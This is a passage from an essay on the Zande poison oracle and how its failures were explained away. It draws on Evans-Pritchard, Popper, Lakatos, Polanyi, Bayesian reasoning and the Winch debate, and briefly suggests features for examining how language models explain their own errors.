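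Eventually somebody in the neighbourhood died, and the relatives asked the poison oracle whether this was the victim. If the answer was no, they waited for another death. If it was yes, they took the wings of the dead fowls to the prince, who consulted his own oracle. If his oracle contradicted theirs, they went back to waiting. If it agreed, they hung the wings in a tree beside a busy path, together with the boy's clothes and mat, to announce that they had done their duty. The magician then destroyed the medicines.

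No result of this procedure counted as a failure. A "no" from either oracle meant only that the magic had not finished its work, and sooner or later there would be another neighbour whose death they could ask about. Asking about people who were already dead also protected the oracle, since their survival could not prove it wrong.

The difficulty was that the dead man had relatives too, and they also believed that a witch had killed him. The table follows three deaths in one neighbourhood.

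| Death | What the dead person's family believes | What another family believes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | A witch killed A | |
| B | A witch killed B | A's family: B was the witch who killed A, and our magic killed B |
| C | A witch killed C | B's family: C was the witch who killed B, and our magic killed C |

B's death completed the vengeance of A's family, and B's family then began its own. In his 1935 paper, Evans-Pritchard says that everyone was satisfied at having avenged his kin and that nobody was "any the worse off". But if the two families had compared verdicts, each would have had reason to doubt the other's oracle, and then perhaps its own.

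Zande families did not compare their oracles' verdicts, because each family kept its victim's name secret. Neighbours could see that a family had stopped mourning, but they could not find out by asking whose death had ended it. Suppose A's relatives believed that their vengeance had killed B. If they learned that B's relatives had also finished their vengeance, they assumed that B's relatives were pretending, to hide that B had been a witch.

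When Evans-Pritchard put the problem to Azande, some suggested that vengeance magic and witchcraft might both play a part in a death. He thought they said this only because he had raised the objection. They could see the contradiction, but it did not bother them so long as they could follow custom and uphold the family's honour.

Smaller misfortunes produced the same kind of disagreement. In one case on Evans-Pritchard's list, a man falls ill after drinking beer. He believes his host used sorcery on him. The host believes the guest had bewitched the grain used for the beer, and that this made him ill. Each accepts the version that favours him, and normally the two versions are not compared.

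Only the prince heard from every family. Zeitlyn, drawing on Evans-Pritchard, says that only royals knew both diagnoses of a death, and that the contradiction had no consequences because they didn't discuss it. When Evans-Pritchard asked Prince Gangura how vengeance magic and witchcraft could both have caused one man's death, the prince smiled and admitted that the present system was not perfect. Other princes said that they did not let a family avenge a man if they knew that vengeance magic had killed him, but Evans-Pritchard thought they were lying.

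Some people outside the courts were suspicious too. A few told Evans-Pritchard that they doubted the honesty of the princes who controlled the oracles, and a few realised that the system was fallacious. But they had no access to other families' verdicts, so they could not cite particular deaths as evidence.

Colonial rule seems to have partly caused the problem. In earlier times, a man whom the prince's oracle held responsible for a death by witchcraft paid compensation or, rarely, was killed on the prince's orders, and that closed the case. Azande believed that opening a witch's body after death would reveal the witchcraft substance, but nobody got permission to examine a man whom the prince had executed, and a man who had paid compensation could not prove that he was not a witch. Under the British, families had only magic to rely on, and the chain of vengeance could go on indefinitely as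 long as they kept quiet about it.

### The king's oracle and the force of custom

Two families' oracles might also disagree openly, as in a lawsuit. The king's oracle then settled the matter without appeal. Evans-Pritchard thought that without this rule there would have been general confusion, because every party could have produced a verdict in its own favour and nobody could have decided between them. Challenging the poison oracle in a legal dispute meant challenging the king, and Evans-Pritchard doubted that the oracle would have kept its prestige in a democratic community.

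The king's oracle was the last link in what Evans-Pritchard calls a coherent system. A death proved witchcraft, magic avenged the death, the poison oracle proved that the magic had worked, and the king's oracle determined whether the poison oracle was accurate. Yet the king's oracle was also benge, and Zeitlyn notes that it did not differ from the others in kind or technique. People therefore settled a dispute about one man's poison by consulting another man's, and the owner's rank decided which was right. Chiefs had little reason to publicise contradictions because, as Evans-Pritchard observed, much of their power depended on controlling the oracles.

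Several of the twenty-two reasons concern the influence of other people more generally. Azande grew up with these beliefs, and many seemed so obvious that they found it hard to understand how foreigners could lack them. A man whose kinsman had died was obliged to make vengeance magic, whatever he thought of it. A good hunter acquired a reputation for magic whether or not he owned any medicines, so people took his success as evidence that magic worked. Stories of successful magic circulated constantly, while failures were presumably retold less often. Most medicines came from foreign peoples, whom Azande believed to know much more about magic. According to Evans-Pritchard, if one man's experience contradicted these beliefs, people considered that experience peculiar or inadequate.

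In 1935 Evans-Pritchard concluded that it was useless to argue with Africans about witchcraft while the institutions connected with it still worked, because people do not easily give up beliefs that they have to act on every day. Later events fit this only in part. Braak (2024), in *Witchcraft, disputes, and trials among the Azande (2014–2016)*, reports that mangu, the witchcraft Evans-Pritchard wrote about, has disappeared among South Sudanese Azande, but that other kinds of witchcraft and magic arise continuously. Azande have also lost benge, the oracle they trusted most, but they still trust oracles. Markó finds that chiefs are using bureaucratic measures to control dabaya, the oracle that replaced benge, and to extend their judicial power.

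### Four features to look for in language models

Anyone who compares a language model's explanations of its errors with those of the Azande can look for four features.

1. The explanation is available before the failure. An explanation that somebody works out afterwards, from the details of what went wrong, does not have this feature, even if it turns out to be false.
2. The blame falls on the particular case. Somebody admits the error but attributes it to this packet, this practitioner or this occasion, and draws no conclusion about others of the same kind.
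3. The failure counts as support for a related belief. This requires a second belief that explains the failure and also gives people a reason to keep relying on whatever failed.
4. Arrangements outside any one mind stop failures accumulating. They may be rules about which questions to ask, when to ask them, who learns the answers and whose answer is final.

The first two features are common. The woman with the flat loaf shows both if she has always said that yeast is unreliable and blames this morning's packet, and she may be right. When the third is present, each failure also strengthens the reasons for carrying on. What a person says or a model writes can show these three features, but checking for the fourth requires finding out who records the errors, who can see the records, and whether anyone adds them up.

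## When is it reasonable to save a belief by blaming something else?

The woman with the flat loaf may be right about the yeast, even if she always blames it. Astronomers and chemists have also saved theories by blaming something else for a failed prediction, and astronomers once discovered a new planet this way. So explaining why a test was void is not in itself a sign of bad reasoning. Philosophers of science have argued for about a century over when it is fair to save a theory like this. One of them, Michael Polanyi, used the Azande to argue that scientists protect their beliefs in much the same way.

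### The Duhem–Quine problem

*How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018), a psychologist's review of why beliefs survive contrary evidence, starts from the French physicist Pierre Duhem's point that physicists can only test hypotheses in groups. If the prediction fails, at least one hypothesis in the group is wrong, but, as with the flat loaf, the result doesn't show which.

Duhem was writing about physics, but in 1951 the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point to beliefs of every kind, including those about geography, history and even logic. He compared them to a fabric that touches experience only along its edges. When an experience conflicts with the beliefs at the edge, a person has a good deal of choice about which beliefs to revise. Philosophers now call the combined claim the Duhem–Quine thesis.

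A Zande man believes that benge gives true answers when nothing interferes with it, and he assumes before a double test that nothing is interfering. If both fowls die, he cannot keep both the belief and the assumption, so he drops the assumption. This is not a fallacy. If he is doing something wrong, it must be in how readily or how often he drops the assumption, or in what he does afterwards.

### Neptune, Vulcan and two tests for a bad rescue

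After Uranus was discovered in 1781, astronomers noticed that it did not move quite as Newton's theory of gravitation predicted. In 1845 Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams, working independently, completed calculations showing that the pull of an unknown planet would explain the irregularities, so they did not have to mean that Newton was wrong. A year later astronomers found the planet, Neptune, with a telescope.

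Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would count against it, so he was suspicious of assumptions added to rescue a theory. But Boudry (2013), in *The Hypothesis That Saves the Day*, notes that Popper allowed them on two conditions when he was more cautious. Scientists must be able to test the new assumption independently, and the rescued theory must rule out at least as much as before. Neptune met both conditions, since anyone with a good telescope could look for it.

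Popper rejected one attempt to rescue the theory of the ether, a substance that physicists once thought filled all space and carried light. Michelson and Morley's experiments in the late nineteenth century seemed to contradict the theory. FitzGerald and Lorentz then proposed that the ether had electrical effects of exactly the size needed to produce the results. Popper complained that this only restored agreement between theory and experiment. But he admitted that anybody could "immunize" any theory against criticism in this way, a word he credits to Hans Albert, and that the only way to avoid this is to decide not to use such methods (quoted in university lecture slides by Ondráček, 2021).

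Imre Lakatos described scientific theories as having a hard core of central claims, which their supporters protect from refutation, and a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses, which they adjust instead. He judged these adjustments as a series rather than one at a time. They are a good sign if they keep producing new predictions and some of these come true, and a bad sign if they only explain results that were already known.

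Le Verrier's next proposal shows how hard it is to apply these tests in advance. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from what Newton's theory predicted, and he suggested that another unseen planet, Vulcan, was responsible. He used the same method as before, and the idea was just as testable. Several astronomers reported seeing Vulcan, and Le Verrier died convinced that it existed, but it did not. Einstein's general theory of relativity later accounted for Mercury's motion without an extra planet, so this time the core theory was at fault.

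Boudry says that astronomers soon dropped Vulcan, mainly because nobody could explain why such a planet should be invisible from Earth. Gershman's account, which includes many reported sightings, suggests that they took longer. But Boudry's point about invisibility, which he takes from the philosopher Jarrett Leplin, holds either way. Failing to find something is only weak evidence against it if there is an independent reason to think nobody could see it. There was no such reason for Vulcan, so each failed search was evidence against it.

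Other philosophers have found Popper's conditions too strict. Adolf Grünbaum pointed out that a rescue may have no known test at first but gain one as instruments improve. Greg Bamford found cases of real progress in which the rescue did not make the theory rule out anything more. Larry Laudan even considered it a merit for a theory to leave room for such moves. Together these objections make it difficult to condemn a new rescue. They offer less support for one like the Zande appeal to witchcraft, which people have used for generations without finding a separate way to check it.

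### Polanyi on Azande and chemists

In *The Stability of Beliefs*, Michael Polanyi (1952) separates beliefs that people openly profess, as in a creed, from beliefs they hold by relying on a framework that interprets whatever happens. He thought such frameworks were much harder to doubt. His examples were Zande magic, Marxism, Freud's psychology and science, and he used the Azande to explain what keeps a framework stable.

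*Circularity* is one source of a belief system's stability. Because objections arrive one at a time, a believer can always answer an objection to one belief by relying on the others, and if somebody then questions one of those, the believer can use the original belief to support it. Polanyi compares this to using a dictionary, where a reader settles a doubt about one word by relying on other words that are not in doubt at the moment.

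Circular reasoning can also involve several people. Polanyi retells a traveller's story about two African men who went looking for honey. One found four trees with honey and the other found only one. When the man who had found four went back, a lion killed him, and a soothsayer declared that his jealous companion had turned into the lion. The companion denied it until the poison ordeal went against him, and then he confessed. He shared his accusers' assumption that somebody must be behind such a death, and he had always trusted the oracle. His confession (the traveller also mentions torture) gave everybody else more reason to trust the oracle.

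Another source is a stock of further explanations for awkward cases. Polanyi calls it the *epicyclical* reserve, after the small circles that astronomers once added to planetary orbits to preserve the idea of uniform circular motion. His main example is the eight Zande explanations for a failed oracle. He also describes a Soviet trial of twelve Poles in which only one, Stypulkowski, refused to confess. The authorities took his refusal as a sign that the other confessions were genuine, which strengthened the case against him.

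Circularity and the reserve protect a belief from attack, while Polanyi's remaining mechanism, *suppressed nucleation*, stops a rival belief from forming. The term comes from chemistry, where a crystal needs a small first cluster of molecules to grow from. To see benge as an ordinary poison, a Zande would have needed to consider many relevant cases together, but without the idea of an ordinary poison, no single case seemed worth remembering. Evans-Pritchard often asked what would happen if someone gave a fowl the poison without speaking to the poison. Azande did not know and were not interested, since nobody had been foolish enough to waste good poison on finding out. If the bird died, they would say that the poison was not good benge and offer the bird's death as proof.

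Polanyi then argues that scientists do all this too, and takes his cases from chemistry. Svante Arrhenius proposed that salts and acids partly split into charged particles in water, and that the split and unsplit forms reach a balance. From the start, measurements fitted his proposal for weak acids, such as the acid in vinegar, but not for common salt or sulphuric acid. For more than thirty years chemists carefully measured the discrepancies, printed them in textbooks as "anomalies of strong electrolytes", and went on assuming that Arrhenius's law applied. Polanyi remembered his amazement when he first heard someone suggest, in about 1919, that the anomalies refuted it. Chemists generally gave up the law only after others had worked out an alternative in detail.

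His other case concerns H. B. Baker, who reported from the 1890s onwards that extremely thorough drying could stop some very fast chemical reactions. Baker sometimes dried a sample for as long as three years, so when other chemists failed to get his results, it was reasonable to assume that their samples were not dry enough. By 1952 nobody had disproved the effect, but most chemists had stopped believing in it because their theories had changed, and they saw no point in trying it again.

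Polanyi thought that scientists and Azande select facts in the same way but that "science is more often right in its application of it". He did not think a rule of doubting everything would separate science from magic. Arrhenius's professor, for example, had dismissed his theory because most new theories soon disappear, so this one probably would too. In Polanyi's view, a person who prefers science to magic can give reasons, but must in the end declare a commitment to science that no neutral argument establishes.

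The two chemical cases seem to support him to different degrees. Baker's is uncomfortably close to benge, because a sample's failure to behave as expected was itself taken as a sign that it was not dry enough. The chemists who held on to Arrhenius's law, unlike Azande, kept a pooled record of the failures, with numbers, where any student could look them up. They also admitted that they could not explain the anomalies, which left the question open in a way that blaming a witch for spoiling the test does not.

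### Popper's objection

Popper chaired the London meeting at which Polanyi read the paper, and he disliked it. Jacobs and Mullins, in *Michael Polanyi and Karl Popper*, print a letter he sent Polanyi afterwards, very probably in the summer of 1952. He grants that the parallel between the Azande and modern science is "far reaching and interesting", but insists that there are structural differences. He adds that anyone can explain these away with epicyclical arguments, which he had pointed out in 1934 are always possible. What he calls faith in reason means recognising the differences and declining to explain them away. Anyone who asserts that science and Zande belief have the same structure has abandoned reason, he writes, and will end up in relativism, scepticism or mysticism.

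Popper also anticipates the reply that nobody can be certain, or prove, that a given argument is not just another epicycle. He asks why anyone should need certainty or proof. In his view, people turned to relativism because they had demanded certainty from reason and been disappointed.

The letter never states what the structural differences are, though it has no point 5, so a sheet may be missing. Jacobs and Mullins think Popper probably meant falsifiability, and that he may have regarded Zande beliefs as testable in principle but thought the way people defended them protected them in practice. If so, he and Polanyi were closer than the letter's tone suggests. Both thought science depends on a commitment that evidence alone cannot justify, but they disagreed about whether people who have made that commitment then treat failures differently. The thirty years of tabulated anomalies suggest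 that they sometimes do, which supports Popper better than anything in his letter does.

### The oracle and Bayes' rule

Neither Popper nor Lakatos says how much confidence a believer should lose while waiting for a rescue to prove itself. Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory for revising a degree of belief, gives an answer if one is willing to put numbers on the beliefs involved. Let O be the belief that the oracle tells the truth when nothing interferes, and let c be a contradiction in a double test. Then:

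P(O | c) = P(c | O) × P(O) ÷ [P(c | O) × P(O) + P(c | not O) × P(not O)]

P(O) is the person's confidence in the oracle before the contradiction, and P(O | c) is their confidence after it. P(c | O) and P(c | not O) are the probabilities of a contradiction if the belief is true and if it is false.

Suppose a householder is 95 per cent sure that the oracle works, and thinks that something interferes with 40 per cent of double tests. He expects a contradiction in 2 per cent of tests without interference, perhaps through a slip in the questioning, and in half of tests with it. He would also expect contradictions in half of all tests if the oracle were worthless and the birds died by chance. Nobody measured how sure any Zande was, and these numbers are invented, except that chance does produce contradictions half the time if each fowl is as likely to die as to live.

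If the oracle is true, the probability of a contradiction is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.212. So after one contradiction:

P(O | c) = (0.212 × 0.95) ÷ (0.212 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.2014 ÷ 0.2264 ≈ 0.89

His confidence in the oracle falls only from 0.95 to 0.89, while his suspicion of interference rises much more. If the oracle is true, the probability that something interfered with this test rises from 0.4 to 0.2 ÷ 0.212, or about 0.94. If he also allows for the oracle being worthless, and thinks interference is equally common in that case, the probability is 0.88. Either way, given his own beliefs, he is right to blame interference and keep consulting benge.

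Gershman takes a general version of this result from the philosopher Michael Strevens. Let h be a core belief, a an auxiliary assumption, and d a result that rules out only the combination of the two:

P(h | d) = P(h) × [1 − P(a | h)] ÷ [1 − P(a | h) × P(h)]

The core belief always loses some probability, but only a little if the person was very sure of it and less sure of the auxiliary. With 0.95 for the oracle and 0.6 for the absence of interference, the formula gives 0.88 for the oracle. This is slightly lower than before because the formula treats a contradiction without interference as impossible. If the householder had been 99 per cent sure that nothing was interfering, his confidence in the oracle would have fallen to 0.16.

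Gershman argues from this that people who keep a belief despite contrary evidence need not be biased. In an experiment by Gershman and colleagues, volunteers chose between two mines, each with a fixed chance of yielding gold or rocks. In one condition, they knew that a bandit sometimes replaced the mine's contents with rocks. In the other, they knew that a tycoon sometimes replaced the contents with gold. Volunteers learned less from finding rocks in the bandit condition. This was reasonable, but the bandit was part of the game and the experimenters had told them about him.

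However, thirty years of contradictions are much stronger evidence against a belief than one. The table assumes that the tests are independent and that half of them produce contradictions, as expected by chance.

| Tests so far | Belief in the oracle if interference affects 40% of tests | Belief in the oracle if interference affects 95% of tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 10, with 5 contradictions | 0.72 | 0.95 |
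| 40, with 20 contradictions | 0.006 | 0.95 |

If interference affects 40 per cent of tests, a true oracle should contradict itself in about a fifth of them. Each consistent verdict raises the householder's confidence in benge a little, and his confidence could keep growing as long as contradictions stayed below roughly 35 per cent. If half the tests produce contradictions, his belief collapses. He can avoid this only by resetting his confidence to 0.95 after each contradiction, as though explaining it had cancelled it. Each of his twenty explanations would probably be right on its own. But he expected interference to produce a contradiction only half the time, so if it caused all twenty, it probably affected nearly all forty tests.

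Suppose he accepts this and raises his estimate of interference to 95 per cent. His belief in the oracle now barely changes (it is 0.948 after forty tests), because a true oracle with that much interference behaves almost like a worthless one. But only one test in twenty is now free of interference, and even among tests that give a consistent verdict, the proportion is only about 9 per cent. If an undisturbed verdict is always right and a disturbed one is right half the time, his verdicts are right about 55 per cent of the time, which is little better than a coin toss, even though he still believes that benge is always right when nothing interferes with it.

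Bayes' rule alone doesn't prevent a belief from becoming useless, and he could reach that point without being stubborn. If he had started out undecided, giving equal weight to interference rates of 40 and 95 per cent, the forty tests would have left his belief in the oracle at 0.90 and made him almost certain that the rate was 95 per cent.

Critics of this way of modelling the mind object that a theorist who can choose the starting numbers can make almost anything look rational. The numbers do matter here. A person whose belief in the oracle started at 0.5 would drop to 0.30 after a single contradiction. If the householder thought that interference affected half of all tests and always produced a contradiction, a contradiction would raise his belief very slightly, because a true oracle would then contradict itself a little more often than a worthless one. Gershman replies that the theory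 makes definite predictions about how people change their minds once someone has measured their starting beliefs, but concedes that nobody has yet measured them systematically for auxiliary hypotheses. The calculation therefore shows that a believer *could* reasonably discount a contradiction, but it is not evidence that Azande reasoned this way.

### Excuses without constraints

On Gershman's account, an ad hoc hypothesis is just one that was improbable beforehand and fits the result well. Boudry thinks the term should remain a criticism, and examines blatant cases to find out what is wrong with them.

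Many examples come from parapsychology, the study of supposed powers such as telepathy. When experiments failed, some parapsychologists suggested that sceptical observers gave off a negative force that cancelled the effect. Others noticed that sloppy experiments gave better results than careful ones and proposed that methodological errors stimulated psychic powers. Anyone who accepts these explanations can account for every negative result, but the explanations predict the same results we would see if there were no such powers.

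Boudry objects that nothing limits when people may use an excuse of this kind. People also use it selectively. An astrologer whose forecast has failed may say that the moment of conception matters more than the moment of birth, but not mention conception when a forecast based on the birth date comes true. If conception mattered, it ought to cast doubt on the successful forecasts as well.

Boudry also uses a distinction he drew earlier with J. Braeckman between two ways of making a belief invulnerable. An *immunizing strategy* is an argument that comes from outside the belief system and protects it. An *epistemic defence mechanism* is part of the system's own structure. His example is a healing ritual with many procedures and taboos, where people judge whether they performed it properly partly by whether the patient recovers. He counts the Azande's secondary elaborations as defence mechanisms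 of this kind. Nobody has to plan such a defence, and he warns against taking words like "strategy" literally. A Zande who blamed witchcraft was applying what he already believed rather than dodging the evidence, just as a doctor does when blaming a virus.

That comparison with a doctor is limited, because the doctor can test for the virus. Boudry makes a similar point about a scientist who sees something unexpected under a microscope and suspects that something went wrong. The scientist may well use the same words as the ritual healer, but can check independently whether something did go wrong.

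By this standard, the wrong creeper was a better explanation than witchcraft, because witchcraft fitted more kinds of failure and people at a consultation could check for it only by asking benge.

### What makes a rescue fair

In the 1920s Ernest Rutherford's laboratory and Hans Pettersson's disagreed about whether certain atoms gave off particles when bombarded. Pettersson's assistants reported the flashes that such particles would produce on a screen, and Rutherford's did not. Rutherford's side could have kept blaming Pettersson's assistants without evidence, but Gershman recounts that James Chadwick tested them and found that they reported just as many flashes when no particles could have been present.

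Chadwick's check resembles the Zande question about spearing the moon, in that everyone knew the right answer beforehand. But he used it to find out whether the observers could tell particles from no particles, and if they could, the result could easily have gone against his explanation. A fair rescue mainly needs some way to find out whether the blamed factor was really at work, other than the failure it is supposed to explain. The check need not be available at once. Until somebody makes it, the failure should stay on the record and slightly lower confidence in the core belief, as one contradiction lowers the householder's confidence by 0.06. A belief is insulated when people treat the explanation as settling the matter and start afresh after each failure.

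An explanation that excuses a belief's failures must, to be fair, also be applied to its successes. If witches disturb enough tests to explain why half of them are contradictory, they must also disturb most of the consistent ones, and a man should hesitate to accuse a neighbour because of one consistent test. Azande did look for interference when two answers conflicted, when a bird died strangely or when later events proved a verdict wrong. But when the answers agreed, with one fowl dying and the next surviving, they generally accepted the verdict and acted on it.

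## Is the picture of a closed Zande belief system right?

Azande can have trusted benge too readily only if they held a belief about it that events could support or undermine. The British philosopher Peter Winch denied that they held such a belief in his 1964 essay "Understanding a Primitive Society". Other critics accept that they did but disagree about why it lasted, and some doubt that Zande ideas were as orderly as Evans-Pritchard made them look.

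Writers on the Azande use the word "closed" in two senses. *Understanding in Philosophical Anthropology* calls a system closed if it accounts for its own failures, which is the sense that matters for insulation from disconfirmation. The anthropologist Robin Horton called a culture closed if its members had no developed awareness of alternatives to their theories. Beliefs can be closed in one sense without being closed in the other. A physicist who knows several rival theories can explain away every failure of a favourite one. Someone who has never heard of an alternative to benge could still notice that half the double tests were void.

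### Winch's objection

In *Para comprender a una sociedad primitiva*, the Spanish version of the essay, Winch sets out to raise difficulties about Evans-Pritchard's approach and to answer the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who had criticised both Winch and Evans-Pritchard.

Winch and Evans-Pritchard agreed that Azande did not reason badly. Evans-Pritchard distinguished logical thought from scientific thought in a 1936 essay, quoted in Dennis and Rooke's *Zande magic and the Dawkins delusion*. A potter who knows that grit breaks pots and looks for grit in a broken one is thinking both logically and scientifically. A man who believes that witches cause sickness and asks an oracle which witch has made his brother ill is thinking logically but unscientifically. On this view, the man reasons correctly from a false premise. Winch objected to the claim that scientific premises agree with reality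 and Zande premises do not.

Mounce (1973) sets out the argument in *Understanding a Primitive Society*, a reply that reuses Winch's title. Evans-Pritchard can compare science and magic with reality only if he has an idea of reality that belongs to neither. But people learn what "real" means by using a language, and they distinguish the real from the unreal differently in different activities. So he can judge magic only by the scientific idea of reality, which would be fair only if magic were an attempt at science.

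Winch thought the picture of a closed Zande belief system was wrong. Azande treated the oracle's answers as guides to action and kept consulting it whatever happened afterwards. Their ideas about witchcraft were not a theory for understanding the world. In words that *Synopsis of Winch* quotes, the one who misunderstood was a European "obsessed with pressing Zande thought where it would not naturally go", that is, to a contradiction.

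*Evans-Pritchard's mistake* (2014), a blog post that works through Winch's essay, reads Winch as objecting only when someone offers agreement with reality as a neutral justification for preferring science. Winch can easily be misread as saying that nobody may disagree with a Zande about witches. The post points out that this would be absurd, since to believe something is already to believe that it agrees with reality. Winch's worry is fair because Evans-Pritchard defined mystical notions partly as those that credit things with qualities "which they do not possess", so he could not call a Zande idea mystical without also calling it false.

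### The parody

Winch made his point most memorably by rewriting a passage of the 1937 book. Palmié prints both versions in *Unhinged*, and the main changes are these.

| Evans-Pritchard | Winch's parody |
| --- | --- |
| Azande watch the oracle as we do, but subordinate what they see to their beliefs | Europeans watch it as Azande do, but subordinate what they see to their beliefs |
| Take any argument that would demolish Zande claims for the oracle | Take any argument that would refute European scepticism about the oracle |
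| In Zande terms, it would support their whole structure of belief | In European terms, it would support their whole structure of belief |
| Mystical notions never too crudely contradict sensory experience | Scientific notions never too crudely contradict mystical experience |

The parody fits Evans-Pritchard rather well. Palmié recalls that Evans-Pritchard once thought he saw witchcraft moving through the night sky and quickly found an ordinary explanation. Evans-Pritchard also wrote that witches, as Azande conceived them, "cannot exist", which is a stronger claim than saying he had looked and found none. Palmié compares this claim to what the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein called a hinge, a proposition people hold fixed so that they can doubt other things.

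But the exchange leaves out what each side could do next. A European sceptic could say in advance what result would be hard to explain away, such as benge correctly answering ninety-five of a hundred questions whose answers were known, but not to the people asking them. The sceptic would probably suspect a trick first, and would then have to look for one. Winch's version shows that both sides interpret a dying fowl through what they already believe, but not that a long run of results would leave both equally unmoved.

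### False answers and second tests

Mounce accepts Winch's argument about reality but thinks it proves less than Winch supposed. It shows only that magic may have its own standards of what is real, and one must still look at a particular practice to see whether it does. A practice doesn't have its own standards of reality just because it is a separate activity. Needlework and cookery are distinct, yet nobody needs a different concept of reality to move from one to the other.

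Winch took the fact that Azande kept consulting benge even when it turned out wrong as evidence that its answers were not predictions. Evans-Pritchard had explained the same fact by secondary elaborations, and Mounce asks why Azande needed them. If an answer was never supposed to be true, its being false should not have mattered to them, but they went to some trouble to explain it away.

Mounce makes a similar point about the second fowl. Suppose a man asks whether Ndoruma put bad medicine on the roof of his hut, and the first fowl dies, which means yes. If the verdict *made* Ndoruma responsible, there would be nothing left to check. The man tests a second fowl because he wants to know whether Ndoruma really did it, just as he might test a witness who could be lying. Mounce contrasts this with a scene in Tolstoy in which Caucasian tribesmen, cornered by Russian cavalry, sing a death lament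 and tie themselves together. They never meant the ceremony to save them, so their deaths don't show that it failed.

This seems to settle the narrower question against Winch. The secondary elaborations that protected the belief are also the best evidence that the Azande held it.

Mounce nevertheless hesitates to call that belief a mistake. He imagines someone who has to stick a pin into a drawing of his mother's eye and soon afterwards hears that she is going blind. He may be unable to resist the thought that he caused it, though he has no evidence and would call the idea absurd on reflection. Mounce thinks Zande magic grew out of reactions like this. That could help explain why failures had so little effect, since people who did not arrive at an idea by weighing evidence may not think of giving it up when the evidence goes against it.

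MacIntyre and Winch disagreed about whether outsiders may criticise at all. MacIntyre's example, which Dennis and Rooke take up, was of Aboriginal Australians who carry a stick or stone and treat it as the owner's soul. He could make no sense of this, and concluded that describing people's own rules for using an idea is sometimes not enough and that one can also criticise what they do. Winch replied that MacIntyre used "intelligible" to mean both what makes sense to us and what makes sense to the people concerned. Dennis and Rooke side with Winch. They think Evans-Pritchard also confused understanding a way of life with explaining it as a series of errors, although he did so little explaining of that kind that it hardly damaged his book.

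They are right that one can learn how to consult benge without deciding whether it works. But Evans-Pritchard did both. He ran his household by the oracle and argued competently in its terms, and he still thought it told him nothing. The two tasks are different, and he could do each without spoiling the other. (Winch's idea that concepts get their sense from shared activities comes up again in arguments about whether a language model can believe anything.)

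### Horton and the awareness of alternatives

Horton, who did fieldwork among the Kalabari of the Niger Delta, saw African religious thought as a kind of theory. When a diviner traces a stubborn illness to an ancestor who is angry about how the patient has treated his kin, the diviner explains something visible by something unseen, as scientists do. The difference, Horton (1967) argues in *African Traditional Thought and Western Science*, is that people in traditional cultures have no developed awareness of alternatives to their established theories.

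Horton therefore expected people to accept the established ideas absolutely, because they have no other ideas from which to question them, and to find any challenge frightening, because losing the ideas would leave only chaos. He cites an Ijo man who, when a missionary told him to throw away his old gods, asked whether the missionary's God really wanted people to climb a tall palm tree, let go and fall. For the Azande, Horton relies on Evans-Pritchard's remark that the web of belief is the texture of a Zande's thought and "he cannot think that his thought is wrong".

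One objection is that scientists know about alternatives and protect their theories anyway. The chemists in Polanyi's account kept Arrhenius's law for more than thirty years despite their own measurements. Horton himself says that scientists have never bothered to test magic, because they reject it on deeper grounds. So knowing that other ideas exist does not guarantee that people will consider them.

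Yet the chemists' case also supports Horton a little. The chemists generally gave up the law only once they had a usable replacement, and knowing that theories can be wrong had not been enough. A Zande who doubted benge was in a similar position, but he also had to decide soon whom to ask about his wife's illness.

Azande may have been more aware of alternatives to their beliefs than Horton's argument requires. Evans-Pritchard met a few who realised that the system was fallacious, which is hard to reconcile with his remark about the texture of thought. Azande also lived under officials who denied that witchcraft could kill, and alongside Evans-Pritchard, who argued with them constantly. They compared one oracle with another, and bought foreign medicines because they believed foreigners knew more. But most of them seem to have had no way of managing without any oracle.

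Over the past century, Azande have encountered many alternatives to witchcraft explanations. Braak describes South Sudanese Azande who live with hospitals, churches, Facebook and state courts. Some try a doctor first and turn to witchcraft explanations if the treatment fails, and doctors occasionally suggest this. A man in the town of Nzara confessed to using *ngua*, or medicine, to cause a fatal traffic accident some four hundred kilometres away. The judge acquitted him for lack of evidence but still wondered whether he was guilty. These cases do not refute Horton, who claimed only that awareness of alternatives sets the stage for a scientific outlook. They do show that people can know the alternatives well and use them alongside witchcraft explanations, now taking a failed treatment as evidence of a witch.

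The anthropologist Michael Taussig rejected the label "closed system" for another reason. Evens reports in *Witchcraft and self craft* that Taussig thought coincidence and sorcery raise questions about a person's whole surroundings, and so open the world up as much as they close it. Evens remembers his teacher, Max Gluckman, telephoning to cancel an appointment because his dentures had broken. Gluckman asked why they had broken just then, and why he would put it down to chance. A Zande in his position would have had more to investigate, but he would have used the oracle to investigate his neighbours, and in that respect the system was still closed in Evans-Pritchard's sense.

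### The dispute over Zande logic

The contradiction that Winch thought Europeans were wrong to press concerns inherited witchcraft. French (2011), in *Partial Structures and the Logic of Azande*, gives the argument in a form that he takes from Jennings:

1. All witches, and only witches, have witchcraft substance in their bodies.
2. A witch's children of the same sex always inherit the substance.
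3. The members of a clan are related to one another through the male line.
4. One man of the clan is a witch.
5. Therefore every man of the clan is a witch.

Strictly, this also assumes that a man can get the substance only from his father. Then one can reason from the known witch up to the founder of the clan, and from the founder down to all his male descendants. By the same assumption, if people opened a dead man's body and found no substance, his entire male line should have been innocent. It would therefore be a contradiction for a clan to include both a witch and a man without the substance, unless somebody said that one of them was illegitimate.

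Philosophers and sociologists have explained in three main ways why Azande followed this argument but rejected its conclusion.

Barry Barnes and David Bloor, sociologists of knowledge, held that logic is a body of learned conventions that can differ between cultures. Barnes and Jennings therefore suggested that Zande beliefs contain no contradiction by the Azande's own rules. French complains that they never say what these rules were. David Cooper had proposed some, those of a three-valued logic devised by the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, in which a statement can be true, false or indeterminate. If the Azande regarded the second premise as untestable and therefore indeterminate, the conclusion would no longer follow as true.

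Merrilee Salmon showed why this fails. The three truth values are 1 for true, ½ for indeterminate and 0 for false. The negation of a statement with value *v* has value 1 − *v*, and a conjunction takes the lower value of its two parts. So "all Azande are witches and not all Azande are witches" is indeterminate only if both halves are. But Azande had opened bodies and found no witchcraft substance, so they would have called "not all Azande are witches" true. She also objected that Cooper had confused what people cannot test directly with what they cannot test at all.

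On Salmon's own reading, which Timm Triplett shares, Azande reasoned in the ordinary way, rejecting a premise because they saw that the conclusion was unacceptable. Some said that witchcraft substance could be "cool" and inactive, so a man could have it without being a witch in any way that mattered. Others said that only close relatives of a witch inherited it. Jennings replied that these were individuals' answers to an anthropologist's question, and that no Zande institution had adopted them.

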